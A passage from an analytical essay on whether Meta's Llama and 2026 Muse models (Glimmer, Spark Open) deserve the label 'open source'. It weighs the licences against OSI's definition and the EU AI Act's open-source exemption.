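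Treating openness as a spectrum would not necessarily help Meta. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* describes a three-tier framework from the Linux Foundation in which each component should have an OSI-approved or equivalent licence. Llama's licence would seem to keep it out of even the lowest tier.

### Whether the critics helped Meta

In its post on the Llama 3 licences, the Open Source Initiative accused "a couple of individuals", whom it did not name, of supporting Meta's open-washing and spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt. Maffulli made a similar accusation in a comment on Schneier's blog, saying that a few people were spreading misinformation in bad faith and "playing into Meta's argument" that there are several definitions and Meta's is as good as any.

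The charge has some basis if it concerns only effects, because a company that says nobody agrees on a definition benefits when prominent people attack the best-known one. But it is unfair as an accusation of bad faith against the critics who can be identified, since most of them also reject Meta's label. Schneier rejected it in the post Maffulli was replying to. Brock's organisation, OpenUK, wrote in *AI Openness* (2026) that Llama 2 was "never open source". The charge is also hard to reconcile with OSI's own view that the new definition is not needed to rule out Llama as open source.

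| Critic | What the critic wants | View of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier | Public training data, or the name "open weights" | Open source in name only |
| Open Future | Several tiers, with "open source" kept for models with open data | Partially open at best |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse | A graded judgement of each component | At best open weights |
| OpenUK | Under Brock, for OSI to keep to software | Llama 2 was never open source |

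Their disagreement supports Meta's claim that no single definition exists, but it doesn't support calling Llama open source, because people with incompatible standards agree that it isn't. Two weeks before OSI published its definition, Dingemanse (2024) wrote that Llama could not be called open source "under any reasonable definition of the term". He was not applying OSI's test, since he considered BloomZ's claim to the term well-founded despite the model's restrictions. Mitchell comes closest to Meta's position, since he regards "open source AI" as a malleable buzzword. If he is right, Meta's use of the term is no worse than anyone else's, but developers also can't learn from it what Llama's licence permits.

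### What the label is worth in EU law

The term "open source" has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, but waives some of these duties for models under a "free and open-source licence". Exempt providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build the model into their products, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

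In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called the planned exemption potentially alarming, because it rewarded companies for claiming the label and left officials to decide what it meant. The European Commission defined it in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider may not charge for any of this, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Disqualifying licence terms include "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as a requirement to get further permission above a certain number of monthly active users. The Commission names no company, but its example matches Llama's clause almost exactly, and such a clause is enough to rule out the exemption.

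The Commission is more lenient than OSI about forbidden uses. It lets providers restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Meta's ban on weapons work could well pass this test. Its ban on electricity companies using Llama to help run the grid would be harder to defend as proportionate, because it applies however small the risk.

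Llama may fail on two further points. The Commission says that checks on who gets access must not unfairly discriminate between people, for example by country of origin. Llama 4's licence terms withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU. The Commission also treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security, a condition Meta's download form would have to meet.

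Meta must therefore meet the ordinary obligations for Llama, though not all of them immediately. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says its guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, so it will have to demonstrate compliance another way.

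Excluding EU companies probably does not release Meta from these duties. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid being the provider if it clearly rules out distribution and use of the model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. The duties then pass to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. Meta's clause does not meet this condition because it lets Europeans use products that contain Llama 4.

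Even if Meta removed the disqualifying terms, it would still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and would have to publish a summary of the content used for training, as every provider must. The Commission requires this because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, which normally include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe and secure, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

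EU law is strict about licence restrictions but requires developers to release much less than OSI does. A company could publish weights under a permissive licence, withhold its training code, provide only a summary of its training data and still qualify as open source under the AI Act. Meta could probably qualify a smaller Llama model for the exemption by changing its terms of access, without meeting OSI's requirements for code and data.

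## Meta's licences and wording from 2025 to 2026

In August 2026, Meta released a small model on permissive terms as part of a new family called Muse, not Llama. The company had grown warier of publishing weights in the sixteen months since Llama 4, and had not published those of its first Muse model.

### The letter of 2025 and the closed Muse Spark

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that surpasses human ability and works for individual users. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In that remark he used "open source" as a verb meaning to publish a model, so he was warning that Meta might withhold some models, but he did not specify the terms for those it released.

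On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its nine-month-old division Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model as a closed alternative to Llama that led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding. Developers can use Muse Spark only through Meta's API, which connects them to the model on Meta's own servers, according to the software vendor Mixpeek.

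### "Open source" in Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg explained his position more fully in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He argues that no single superintelligence can be benevolent to everyone, so safety depends on spreading the technology widely enough for people and institutions to keep each other in check. He sees open source as one way to spread it.

He uses the term more than a dozen times, for AI models, software, an "ecosystem" and the biological models of Biohub, a research organisation he started with Priscilla Chan. He does not define it, and he never writes "open weight". He writes "open models" once, referring to the models Hugging Face used to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

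The lack of a definition weakens his argument about security. He writes that open source systems have proved more secure because more people can find and fix their flaws, and he expects widely deployed AI models to have a similar effect. Outsiders find flaws in software by reading its source code, but a model's weights alone don't allow that. Part of the argument still holds, because anyone who can run a capable model can use it to look for flaws in their own software, as Hugging Face did. That requires only the weights and a licence that allows the work, while OSI's definition of open source AI requires more.

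Zuckerberg also complains that American developers face more restrictions on using training data than foreign ones, and he wants US policy to reduce these restrictions. He does not discuss whether developers should disclose the data.

Near the end he promises that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". The word "resume" suggests that he still counted Llama as open source, though he does not name it.

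### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributed the change of course to rising costs and to businesses that wanted control of their models. The article used the terms loosely, describing the coming release of Muse Spark 1.2 as both "open source" and "open weight". On its developer site, Meta calls Glimmer "an open-weight model".

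Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and compressed versions can run on a well-equipped home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, one of the model's pages on Hugging Face, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that OSI has approved. Anyone may use the model for any purpose, change it, sell it and pass it on, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. A company needs no permission from Meta however many users it has, firms in the European Union have the same rights as firms elsewhere, and an electricity company may use Glimmer to run its grid. The licence satisfies points 5 and 6 of the OSD, which Llama's licences do not.

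The model card contains some cautions. Unsloth, a company that adapts models for other people's machines, reproduces the card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. In that copy, Meta lists illegal use, including breaches of trade law, as out of scope and says the model is not intended for people under 18. The card also refers to a usage policy, but the link is an unfilled placeholder. Similar rules were contract terms in Llama's licences, but these are outside the licence, much like the reminders about export law that OSI permits. If Meta meant the usage policy to bind everyone, the policy would conflict with the Apache licence.

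Meta discloses far less about how it made the model. The card describes the architecture in detail, down to the number of layers, but covers the sources of the training data in one sentence: public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products, which outside vendors and Meta's staff curated and enriched. This is close to what Meta wrote about Llama 4. Meta names no dataset and does not explain how it filtered the material or where to get the public data, so the description falls well short of the data information that the OSAID requires. Anyone trying to build an equivalent model would also need to know what Muse Spark contributed during distillation.

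Unsloth also reproduces Meta's list of released materials, which contains the full-precision weights, two compressed versions, a component that processes images and another that speeds up text generation. The list does not include Meta's training code, which the OSAID also requires.

EU law requires a summary of training content, so Meta has also published one for Muse Spark. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its Irish subsidiary fills in a form whose questions include which kinds of data the model learned from and roughly how much of each. *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. The summary does not cover Glimmer, and the EU did not design the form to let anyone rebuild a model.

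Glimmer therefore has an open source licence but fails the OSAID. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) summarises a similar verdict from Amanda Brock of OpenUK. Brock praised "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" but did not consider the model fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data, code and other components. She had questioned whether OSI should define open source AI at all, but her objection to Glimmer concerns much the same components that OSI added in its definition.

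OSI could argue that Llama wasn't open source from its licence alone. The case against calling Glimmer "open source" has to rely on the missing data and code, and OSI's critics disagree about how much of either a developer should release. Meta would have had a much better case for calling Glimmer open source than it had for Llama, but its developer site uses the narrower term.

### Muse Spark Open and the Muse Model License

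For its next release, Meta went back to writing its own licence. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. The model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at each step. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) consistently calls the model "open-weight" and uses "open-source" only once, for an app whose code the model edited in a test.

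The announcement describes the new Muse Model License in one sentence, which mentions "limited commercial terms" and free use for many developers. Reports give more detail but differ on the revenue threshold. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it hosts the model for paying customers and has passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the company's entire business, which is twelve times as high. A hosting company with revenue of $60 million a year would need Meta's agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's.

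Either version fails point 5 because it denies larger companies a right that smaller ones receive. On Riley's account, it also fails point 6 because it singles out one line of business. The clause applies to much smaller companies than Llama's user threshold did, but it restricts them less because, as Lambert notes, the new licence still allows internal research and applications. He adds that other developers have set similar thresholds to negotiate a share of the revenue from companies that resell their models. This commercial motive has little to do with preventing misuse.

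Products built on the model must also carry a label, which Lambert gives as "Built with Muse" and Riley as "Built with Muse Spark Open". Like Llama's badge, the label breaches neither point, and Lambert says almost nobody complies with such rules.

The acceptable use policy plainly breaches point 6. Riley reports that it bans military and critical infrastructure uses, and Lambert says the policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of open source software. An electricity company may therefore run its grid with Glimmer but not with Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open is larger and more capable, but that cannot fully explain the ban, because Meta imposed the same one on Llama 2, a far weaker model than Glimmer.

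The terms on outputs are the least certain. Lambert reads the licence as applying all these conditions to the model's output and to derivatives, and concludes that developers can't be sure it is safe to generate training data with the model. If he is right, a company that trained its own model on text from Muse Spark Open might have to display Meta's label, obey the use policy and seek an agreement once its revenue was high enough. The breaches of points 5 and 6 would then extend to a model that contains none of Meta's weights.

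This fits poorly with the essay Meta had published two months earlier. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that models' ability to learn from other models is an important principle of the open source ecosystem, and he defended a general freedom to learn from whatever one can observe. Glimmer is closer to that principle, since its licence puts no conditions on outputs and Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses.

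The licence's restrictions also keep Muse Spark Open from meeting the OSAID. Meta released some code with the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) lists support for fine-tuning the model in TorchTitan, a training library, and routines that make it run faster. People can use this code to run the model and train it further, but it is not the code that produced the model.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, presented the release as a way to benefit from the exemptions for open source models in the EU's AI Act. It is doubtful that the model qualifies. Its licence sets a revenue threshold, which has much the same effect as the user thresholds that the European Commission's guidelines rule out, and bans all critical infrastructure work, which may not count as a proportionate restriction. Glimmer is a stronger candidate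 for the exemptions because Meta published its weights and architecture under a licence without such terms.

Meta still keeps its most capable models closed, including Muse Wonder, which it unveiled a few days before Muse Spark Open. According to Kitson, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open source its most advanced technology. Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. The essay contains a similar warning about laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta's policy is compatible with that warning, because a company can sell access to a closed model without keeping it for itself in that sense. But the policy and the warning commit Meta to much less than the essay's praise of open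 source might suggest.

### Licences and adoption

Lambert played down the user threshold when Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. His criticism of the Muse Model License is harsher, but his main concern is commercial. He considers complex, non-standard licences an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers. He thinks that if anything holds Muse Spark Open back, it will be the licence.

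Lambert also doubts that the licence will deter many people. He writes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt, although that could change. No court has tested this licence, and he expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He sees demand for the model because Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. Before October, by his count, Chinese companies had released more than twenty open-weight models better than the best Western one.

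If Lambert is right, Meta has had little practical reason to adopt OSI's terms, since developers used Llama widely despite its licence. His observation is hard to test because nobody has released the same model under two licences to compare the results. Glimmer and Muse Spark Open do not provide that comparison, since one is about 27 times the size of the other and needs far more expensive hardware. A hobbyist who ignores a licence has little to fear from Meta, but a hosting company that advertises the model to paying customers is easy to find, and Meta wrote the revenue threshold for such companies.
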